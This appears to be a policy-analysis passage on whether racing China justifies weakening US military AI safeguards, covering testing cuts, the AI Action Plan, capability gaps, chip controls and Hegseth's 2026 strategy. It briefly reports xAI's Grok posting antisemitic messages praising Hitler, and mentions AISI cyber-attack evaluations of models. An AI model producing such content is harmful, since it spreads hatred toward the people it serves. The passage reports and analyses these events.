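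Commercial motives are the obvious alternative explanation. Bowne, a lawyer in the US armed forces, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they already saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but were put off largely by its contract law and procurement practice. Rivalry among American companies may also have played a part, since each one that accepted military work made it harder for the others to refuse. A company can both want the money and sincerely fear China, and its public statements do not show which mattered more.

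Bowne's finding is also relevant to the cost premise. If contract law was one of the main things keeping AI companies away, the Pentagon could get their technology sooner by changing how it buys, without weakening any test or limit on use.

### DeepSeek and the first orders of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. That order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and the White House called its requirements "onerous". Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to find and undo policies that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". The order does not name China, but Abiri infers that it was an effort to outpace China, which is reasonable given what the administration said later.

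On the day Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was close to the best American ones on several tests and apparently far cheaper to train. The political shock came a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the same day that R1 had proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order. He wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." The revocation and the new order both came before the shock, so it cannot have caused either, but it gave the administration a striking argument for what it had already done.

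Sacks was also wrong about Chinese regulation. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering certain generative AI services to the public, and to keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Abiri cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that the process delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. These rules do not show how carefully the PLA tests its own systems. But R1 came from a country that regulated its AI companies more tightly than Biden's order had regulated American ones, so R1 is poor evidence that such an order would make the United States lose the race.

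DeepSeek could just as easily support a different policy. In his essay, Amodei used it to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China, which would slow its progress without loosening any American safeguard.

### Fewer testers

On 28 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 civilian and military staff to 46. This was the most direct cut to military safeguards that year, though it attracted less attention than others. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services run most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports independently to the defence secretary and Congress. In December 2024 it had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

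Hegseth's memorandum said that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that cutting it would save more than $300 million a year. He justified the cut by pointing to delays and expense, and did not present it as a response to China.

With half the staff, the office cannot examine as many programmes as closely, and AI adds to the work because a system may need new tests each time its developers update it. Defenders of the cut can point out that the services still have to test their weapons and that the office keeps the duties Congress gave it by law. There is no public evidence that the cut has made any AI programme faster. No dangerous system is publicly known to have got through because of it, although such a case would also be harder to find with fewer independent testers.

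### The Action Plan and the July contracts

Before writing its AI strategy, the White House asked companies for advice. Abiri reports that competition with China had become a standard argument in their replies of March 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google complained that policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". The companies that invoked this competition did not all ask for less oversight. Anthropic wanted the government to remove "barriers to rapid AI deployment", but also to build up its own ability to assess powerful models.

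America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race", opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. It also tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, so states with burdensome rules may receive less.

Alongside deregulation, the plan says that military AI must be secure and reliable, proposes a virtual proving ground where the Pentagon could test AI and autonomous systems, and recommends research into how models work and how to control them. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the cut to the testing office two months earlier, because a proving ground still needs someone independent to decide whether a system has passed.

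Meanwhile, the Pentagon was signing contracts with the developers. OpenAI received one in June, and Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI followed on 14 July. Each was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes, including AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks in military and office work. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Doug Matty, said the technology would help maintain an advantage over "our adversaries" but did not name them.

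Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the $200 million contract alone hardly explains why Google dropped its weapons pledge. xAI received its award six days after its chatbot, Grok, had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X, for which xAI apologised. The timing suggests that a public failure to control a chatbot did not deter the Pentagon from choosing its maker as a supplier, although a military prototype is a different product and the Pentagon could still test it before using it.

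### "Mutually Assured Deregulation" and its critics

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University School of Transnational Law, published *Mutually Assured Deregulation* in August 2025. He examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether dropping the rules would make the country safer.

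Others saw race talk as a tool against regulation before Abiri did. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had argued that industry used it to resist antitrust and data privacy rules. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

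Abiri sets out three conditions that must hold for the sacrifice to be worthwhile. The lead a country gains by going faster must last, the rules must slow developers substantially, and the security gained from being first must outweigh the new dangers. The last two conditions closely resemble the cost and risk premises.

He doubts that a lead would last. On one popular ranking, the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. Techniques spread through published research, open-weight models, theft and researchers who change jobs. He argues that a country that gives up safeguards for a lead of a few months takes on a permanent risk.

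Some people who expect superintelligence draw the opposite conclusion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls their view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect self-improving AI to turn a small lead into a lasting one, and Aschenbrenner has written that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Past convergence between American and Chinese models cannot refute this, because it happened while humans still did most of the research. But the argument depends on a sudden acceleration and on the leader keeping control of what it builds. It supports faster frontier research much more than faster adoption of today's AI in drones and headquarters.

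Abiri's best example of how rules affect speed is the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Congress let the agency charge companies fees from 1992 and set deadlines for its decisions. The agency used the fees to hire more reviewers, and its median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This suggests that a government can speed up safety checks by hiring more people to do them. The Pentagon instead tried to gain speed by removing testers.

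His other evidence is mixed. British financial firms that tried out products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40 per cent sooner, but the regulator chose the firms, which may have been better prepared than the rest. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 cost American banks more than $50 billion a year and hit small ones hardest. The six-month delay to Baidu's chatbot also counts against him, because he says the two countries' models are only months apart.

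The strongest argument from those who fear that heavy rules would hand China the lead is that the United States could lose its whole advantage if approval for each new model is slow, even if other rules do no harm. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Europe has few frontier developers, but Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames this mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy.

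Much of this dispute is about rules for companies that serve the public, which affect military AI indirectly, through the models the Pentagon buys. Neither side offers much evidence about the limits that soldiers work under, such as weapon reviews, operational tests and bans on particular uses. A reader could agree with Cruz about state AI laws and still think it unwise to halve the testing office, because the military needs to test whether a drone recognises its target with or without those laws.

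### What surveys show about race talk

Americans tend to want both US leadership in AI and rules for its safety. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Gallup found that 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same poll, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security.

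Most voters choose strict AI rules over faster innovation when pollsters ask them to weigh the two. In March 2025, 62 per cent preferred strict rules even if they slowed innovation, and 20 per cent preferred fewer rules even if that increased risk, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. When the firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority still wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, concluded that the threat of China taking the lead can soften support for restrictions, although only a minority favoured rapid development. Question wording probably accounts for some of the difference, and none of these polls included questions about weapons.

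To test whether talk of an AI race changes opinions, researchers have to show it to a randomly chosen group but not to others. The closest experiment is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a report on a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. One group read a short article in which a national security official urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Another read a warning from Musk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. A control group read no article. All four groups then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

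The official's article made little difference to either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, according to the chapter, but Hawking's had no clear effect, so the result may depend on who gave the warning or on chance. Between 12 and 14 per cent of each group did not answer or said they did not know, according to *Appendix C* of the same report, so missing answers are unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

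The experiment's more serious limitation is that everyone, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. It therefore compared different messages about a race and could not measure the effect of hearing about a race at all. It also asked participants about investment and cooperation, not about testing AI or limiting its use. No published experiment appears to have measured whether talk of a race with China changes support for safeguards on military AI.

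A later survey did include questions about weapons. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analysed the answers of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses in every country. Support for military AI in general was higher among people with hawkish views on foreign policy and, unexpectedly, among people who saw greater risks in AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may regard AI as a dangerous technology that their own country must therefore have. This resembles the race argument, but the survey recorded opinions at a single moment, so it cannot show whether talk of a race produced them.

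## 2022 to 2026: how large the American lead is, and in what

The size of the American lead in AI depends on what is measured, though polls and speeches usually treat it as one thing that a country either has or lacks. The best American models are months ahead of China's, and the United States has several times as much computing power. It is less clear which country uses AI more, and there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first. None of these measures shows which country's armed forces are ahead.

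### Models

Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. China's lag is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. Since 2023 the lag has averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14.

The scores of individual models are less certain than that average suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both released in December 2025, scored 152 and 144.6. Their uncertainty ranges do not overlap, so the American model was very probably better. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, with a range of 139.8 to 153.2. That range includes the score of GPT-5, then the leading American model, so Qwen3-Max may have been level with the frontier or well behind it. The index also leaves out unreleased models, and most of its tests have little to do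 with war.

Attacking computer networks is one military skill that outsiders can measure, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does so regularly. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

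AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, the models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and had not been at the frontier in cyber skills, so V4-Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks.

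The Chinese models were also much cheaper to run. An attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. However, the network had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills. The comparison also excludes Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which showed an unusually large jump in cyber skills in April 2026.

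Two later results disagree about whether Chinese companies have caught up with that jump. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on flaws in the Chrome browser. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee says an American developer found Zhipu's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But they put the interval between the two models at five months, which is within AISI's range of four to seven. If the developer's finding is right, China's lag has stayed about the same through a large American advance.

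AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. This differs from comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies keep some models closed, including Qwen3-Max, and American companies release some open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That figure and the seven-month average for China measure different gaps, so they don't show that the Chinese lag has nearly halved. China's best closed model may be better than its best open one, and American laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released.

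### Distillation

One explanation for the short lag is distillation, in which a company sends a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar answers. The company needs access to the teacher's service but not to its parameters. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers spent $600 teaching a small version of Meta's Llama to follow instructions about as well as a commercial model. Llama had already cost about $82,000 to train, so distillation made the last stage cheap but did not replace the earlier ones.

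On 20 November 2026, the two House committees published the findings of their seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms also help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models.

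Evidence that a company collected those outputs does not show how much of its progress came from them. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese developers could do. A lag of a few months is consistent with the committees' claim, because developers cannot copy a model's answers until that model exists. The lag would also be consistent with Chinese developers learning quickly from published research and from the people they hire.

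DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data could have included text written by AI. DeepSeek has also published training methods that developers elsewhere now use, and copying cannot account for those. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly on the hardest cyber tasks. One possible reason is that American models refuse many requests for attack code, so a model trained on their outputs would have fewer examples to learn from.

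If the committees are right, the race argument is weaker for frontier models, because each American advance also helps China train its own. Building better models faster would do little to lengthen the lead, and catching fraudulent accounts might do more. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers inside AI companies and use powerful new models before the public can. He grants that a better model gives the armed forces an advantage only after they have integrated, tested and deployed it.

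### Chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the targeted chips as "critical for military advantage". Exporters need a licence for chips above set performance levels, and the controls cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and on more chip-making equipment, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

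Chinese companies then turned to renting advanced chips. The October 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered a Chinese customer who rented time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. In 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's global licensing rule. It did not replace the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

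Meanwhile, in December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the restricted chips, directly to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia's shipments to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and a 25 per cent tariff applied to chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

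Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

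A day earlier, the Commerce Department had published a rule on renting out chips, which according to BIS (2026) aims to stop companies from getting round the export controls through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company with a Chinese parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That limit is roughly 760 H200s, at about 15,800 units each by Nvidia's published speeds. The rule can also apply to chips already in place, if the owner starts to rent them to Chinese customers. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

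The Korea Times reports that the restrictions do not apply to systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok, and both also develop leading AI models. The rule could still limit their AI work if officials exempt only the computers that run their shops and video feeds, but some of China's best laboratories could continue to rent if officials exempt everything these companies do.

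### The gap in computing power

There is no precise public figure for how much more computing power the United States has than China. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues counted the AI supercomputers they could identify and found about 75 per cent of the total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, or five to one. They estimated that they had found only a small part of the world's AI computers, and the count is now more than a year and a half old. It also assigned computers to countries by location, so a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers did not count as Chinese.

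Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. That leaves about 60 per cent for Chinese-made chips and legal imports. A strictly enforced rule could remove a large part of China's supply, but American officials had failed for years to stop either smuggling or renting.

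### Do the controls slow China down?

Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia or buy them from smugglers to get around the export controls. Supporters of the controls can point out that few would do so if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as American ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also attributed most of the American advantage in computing power to the controls.

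Opponents argue that the controls create customers for Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, lobbied for the H200 sales, arguing that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors. By August Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). When the November rule came out, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) fell more than 6 per cent, while those of China's largest chip manufacturer rose as much as 9 per cent. Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt China's AI companies and help its chip industry.

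Both sides may be right, because the controls can deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power this year and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in 2030. But when the United States offered H200 chips, Beijing turned most of them away, which weakens Huang's argument. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the controls began. A defender of Huang could reply that the offer came too late, after Beijing had learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers.

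The chip controls also risk Chinese retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the new rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. American weapons manufacturers need some of those minerals, so restrictions meant to slow China's AI could also slow American arms production.

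For military purposes the controls do more to slow the training of new frontier models than to stop PLA units from running finished ones.

### Adoption

China's government has set targets for using AI as well as for inventing it. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to the *Foreign Policy* article that Minval relays, it is not entirely clear what these percentages measure. They might count a factory with one smart camera as well as a factory run largely by AI.

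The article also cites an estimate by the consultancy IDC that nearly half of Chinese industrial companies had deployed specialised models or agents by mid-2025. In 2025 Chinese firms installed 354,000 industrial robots, more than the rest of the world combined. In January 2026 the government set a goal of 1,000 industrial AI agents and 1,000 model enterprises by 2027. But many industrial robots repeat programmed movements and use little AI. Some of the gains are also small. One company in Guangdong trained a model on camera images to check product quality and saves a little over $140,000 a year.

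The argument that adoption matters comes mainly from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues, as Scharre does, that a general-purpose technology shifts power between countries by spreading through many industries. The country that invents it, or dominates the industry that makes it, may not gain the most. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power partly because it spread machine tools across its factories and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American businesses made wider use of computers.

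On this view, a seven-month lead in models matters less than having enough people who can adapt AI to a shipyard or a hospital. Ding does not conclude that China is winning. In a 2023 article he argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If AI Plus is an attempt to fix that weakness, its targets reflect what Beijing thinks China lacks.

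Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied the same reasoning to war. Armies took decades to adopt electricity, and its effects came through many separate uses rather than one decisive weapon. If AI follows that pattern, the armed forces that benefit most will be those with a strong civilian AI industry behind them and the patience to reorganise. AI could spread faster than electricity did, because software is quicker to distribute than power stations are to build, but armed forces would still need the data, networks and trained people to make it useful.

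### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about race rhetoric in 2018. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence came largely from American companies and officials, while Chinese policy concentrated on putting AI to practical use.

Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the US government create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that does most mental work at least as well as people do. In September 2026 Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese government has announced no comparable programme.

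Events since 2025 mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese government. AI Plus is a plan for factories and services. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence. It left 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong to protect its own chipmakers, while a government that believed superintelligence was close and decisive would probably want every chip it could get. Beijing could still be preparing for a longer race in which American supplies would be unreliable.

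Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long described human-level AI as his aim. If Chinese companies' models stay only months behind American ones, the Chinese government could quickly adopt the companies' goal. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would suggest that officials see them as a strategic asset. There is also some evidence of caution. According to Minval, Zhipu held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because of concerns about the model's cyber skills, then published them anyway.

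Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore stronger for the state than for the companies, and it could quickly become outdated. It also has little bearing on the military side of the rival premise, as the PLA's purchases show.

### Why a model lead is not a military lead

Suppose an American company releases a model and a Chinese company matches it six months later. Which armed forces use that level of AI first depends on how long each takes to field it:

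net lead = model lead + China's fielding delay − America's fielding delay

The six-month model lead below is close to the measured gaps. The delays are illustrative, because nobody has published reliable figures for either country.

| Illustrative case | Model lead (months) | China's delay (months) | America's delay (months) | Net American lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast American fielding | 6 | 6 | 1 | +11 |
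| Slow American fielding | 6 | 6 | 18 | −6 |
| Slow fielding, with two months of tests removed | 6 | 6 | 16 | −4 |
| Slow fielding, with the other 16 months halved | 6 | 6 | 10 | +2 |

With a one-month delay, roughly what the Pentagon has aimed for since January 2026, American units get the model 11 months before Chinese units get an equivalent. With an 18-month delay, Chinese units get theirs six months earlier than American units, although the American company was first. The two sides are even if the American delay is 12 months. Even with a Chinese lag of 14 months, the longest Epoch AI has measured since 2023, an 18-month American delay would leave American units only two months ahead.

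This is a good argument for getting models to troops faster. Cutting a month from the time between a model's release and its use by troops helps as much as adding a month to the model lead, and it may be easier, because the Pentagon controls its own procedures but not what Chinese laboratories do. It is a weaker argument for hurrying American laboratories, because releasing a model a few weeks sooner will not make much difference if American forces take 18 months to use it.

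An official deciding which part of the delay to cut needs to know where the time went, which the sum does not show. In the last two rows of the table, safety tests take two of the 18 months, and contracts, funding, security approvals and work on old networks take the rest. Removing every test leaves the United States four months behind, while halving the other delays puts it two months ahead with all its tests in place. The cost premise would be much stronger if testing took 12 of the 18 months.

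The equation also counts a system as fielded on the day it reaches a unit, whether or not it works. If the unit finds that the system misidentifies targets and stops using it for a year, the real delay is 13 months rather than one, and the 11-month lead becomes a one-month deficit.

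## January 2026: the Pentagon ranks delay as the greater risk

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy that set the Pentagon a target of putting new commercial AI models into use within a month of their public release. The strategy, a six-page memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders, is the fullest official statement of the race argument because Hegseth both claims that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment and sets deadlines, performance measures and contract terms based on that claim.

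### Where China comes in

In the memorandum, which the Department of War released that month, Hegseth refers to "adversaries" and an "AI arms race" but never mentions China. He claims that the United States already leads its adversaries in military use of AI, whereas NSCAI had called China a peer in 2021. His claim is compatible with his call for speed, since a leader can lose its lead. In the simplest model of racing, however, a lead also lets a competitor take precautions, and Hegseth does not propose using any of the American lead for testing.

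On 12 January Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX's rocket factory in Texas. Speaking about rivals, he referred to "malign regimes" and authoritarian governments that copy American inventions and distil American models, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. American officials usually direct accusations of distillation at Chinese developers, so many listeners would have thought of China. Lokmat Times' *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit* (2026) quotes him saying the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran a wartime arms race. The steady growth in the PLA's public AI contracts does little to support that comparison, though those contracts probably cover only a small part of its spending.

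Hegseth does name China when he talks about military power in general. *Pentagon chief sounds ‘alarm’ over China’s buildup* (Hunter, Wee and Yong, 2026) describes how he urged Asian allies at a conference in Singapore to spend more on defence to counter China. China is therefore the most likely rival in the January strategy, but "adversaries" also covers Russia and Iran, and neither is close to the United States in AI. The Pentagon may want new tools quickly for a fight with either country, but it would not be in danger of losing an AI race to them.

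### Seven projects and a 30-day rule

Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show the rest of the Pentagon how fast it should work.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Combat | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
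| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Simulations prepare American forces for enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours rather than years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence relies on "dynamic pressure" rather than fixed postures |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Staff get access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Offices learn how to build AI agents for routine tasks |

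Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The leaders had six months, until 9 July, to demonstrate a first version to its intended users. Every service, regional command and defence agency also had to choose at least three of its own projects to run the same way.

The 30-day rule applies to frontier models. Hegseth made a supplier's ability to meet it a "primary procurement criterion", arguing that troops should not work with models that are months or years old. He did not set a different deadline for models in weapons or targeting systems.

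Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's AI office to measure how fast the projects deploy and update their systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on the figures for use and effect. A military exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. He did not ask for a count of errors or accidents. A good measure of mission effect might capture some of them, but a project leader whose budget depends on usage has a reason to promote the tool and little reason to publicise its faults.

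The order does not make clear whether Hegseth considers testing itself an obstacle. He wants to eliminate "blockers to data sharing", and his list continues with security authorisations, test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The word "other" suggests that he counts testing among the obstacles, though he might mean only the things that hold it up, such as a shortage of test ranges. The speech did not settle the matter. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon would treat barriers in the same areas as "operational risks", and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

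Finally, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to start putting any-lawful-use terms into every contract for AI services. These terms remove the supplier's own restrictions, so that only the law and the Pentagon's policies limit use. Anthropic resisted this change.

### What the board can waive

To enforce all this, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board under Michael's office. The board meets monthly. It can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are those the Pentagon imposed on itself, and it refers other obstacles to more senior officials. It cannot set aside an act of Congress, the Constitution or the treaties on the conduct of war. For example, it cannot excuse a major weapon programme from the operational tests that the law requires before full production.

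Three weeks earlier, Congress had set new AI requirements for the Pentagon in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes them. The act gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on protecting AI from attacks such as tampering with a model or hiding instructions in the text it reads. The Pentagon also had to set up a team by June 2026 to write standards for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and ethical principles. Other sections require security standards for AI, protected environments for experiments and a steering committee on future AI.

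The team's framework is not due until June 2027, 11 months after the deadline for the first demonstrations. Congress ordered the Pentagon to write standards but did not forbid it to field a system that fails them. The board may be able to waive the standards for a particular project, unless Congress makes them binding.

Most safeguards written specifically for AI, including Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 manual on testing AI, are Pentagon policy rather than law. Under the manual, the government must test a model on data that the contractor did not use to train it. Without that rule, a contractor could deliver a model that recognises the vehicles in its training pictures but misses the ones in the field. Older laws protect the testing of ships and aircraft much better than the testing of software updates, so the board has the most power over the newest safeguards. The Pentagon appears not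 to have published a list of its waivers, so it is hard to tell whether the board has mostly removed paperwork or has also removed tests.

### A break-even rule for skipping a test

Hegseth ranks delay above imperfect alignment for every system at once. To check that ranking for a single system, an official would need to compare what the Pentagon gains by having it sooner with what it can expect to lose. Skipping a safeguard pays only if

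monthly value of the system × months saved > added chance of failure × cost of failure

Suppose a targeting tool is worth 10 units a month and testing it would take three months. Skipping the test gains 30 units. If skipping it also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a failure that would lose 1,000 units, the expected loss is 50 units, so the military should run the test. In a war, the tool might be worth 30 units a month. Skipping the test would then gain 90 units, which is more than the expected loss, so the military should skip it. The numbers in this example and in the table are invented.

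| Illustrative case | Monthly value | Months saved | Gain | Added chance of failure | Cost of failure | Expected loss | Skip the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10% | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Targeting tool in peacetime | 10 | 3 | 30 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | No |
| Targeting tool in war | 30 | 3 | 90 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | Yes |
| Targeting tool in war, with a one-month test | 30 | 1 | 30 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | No |

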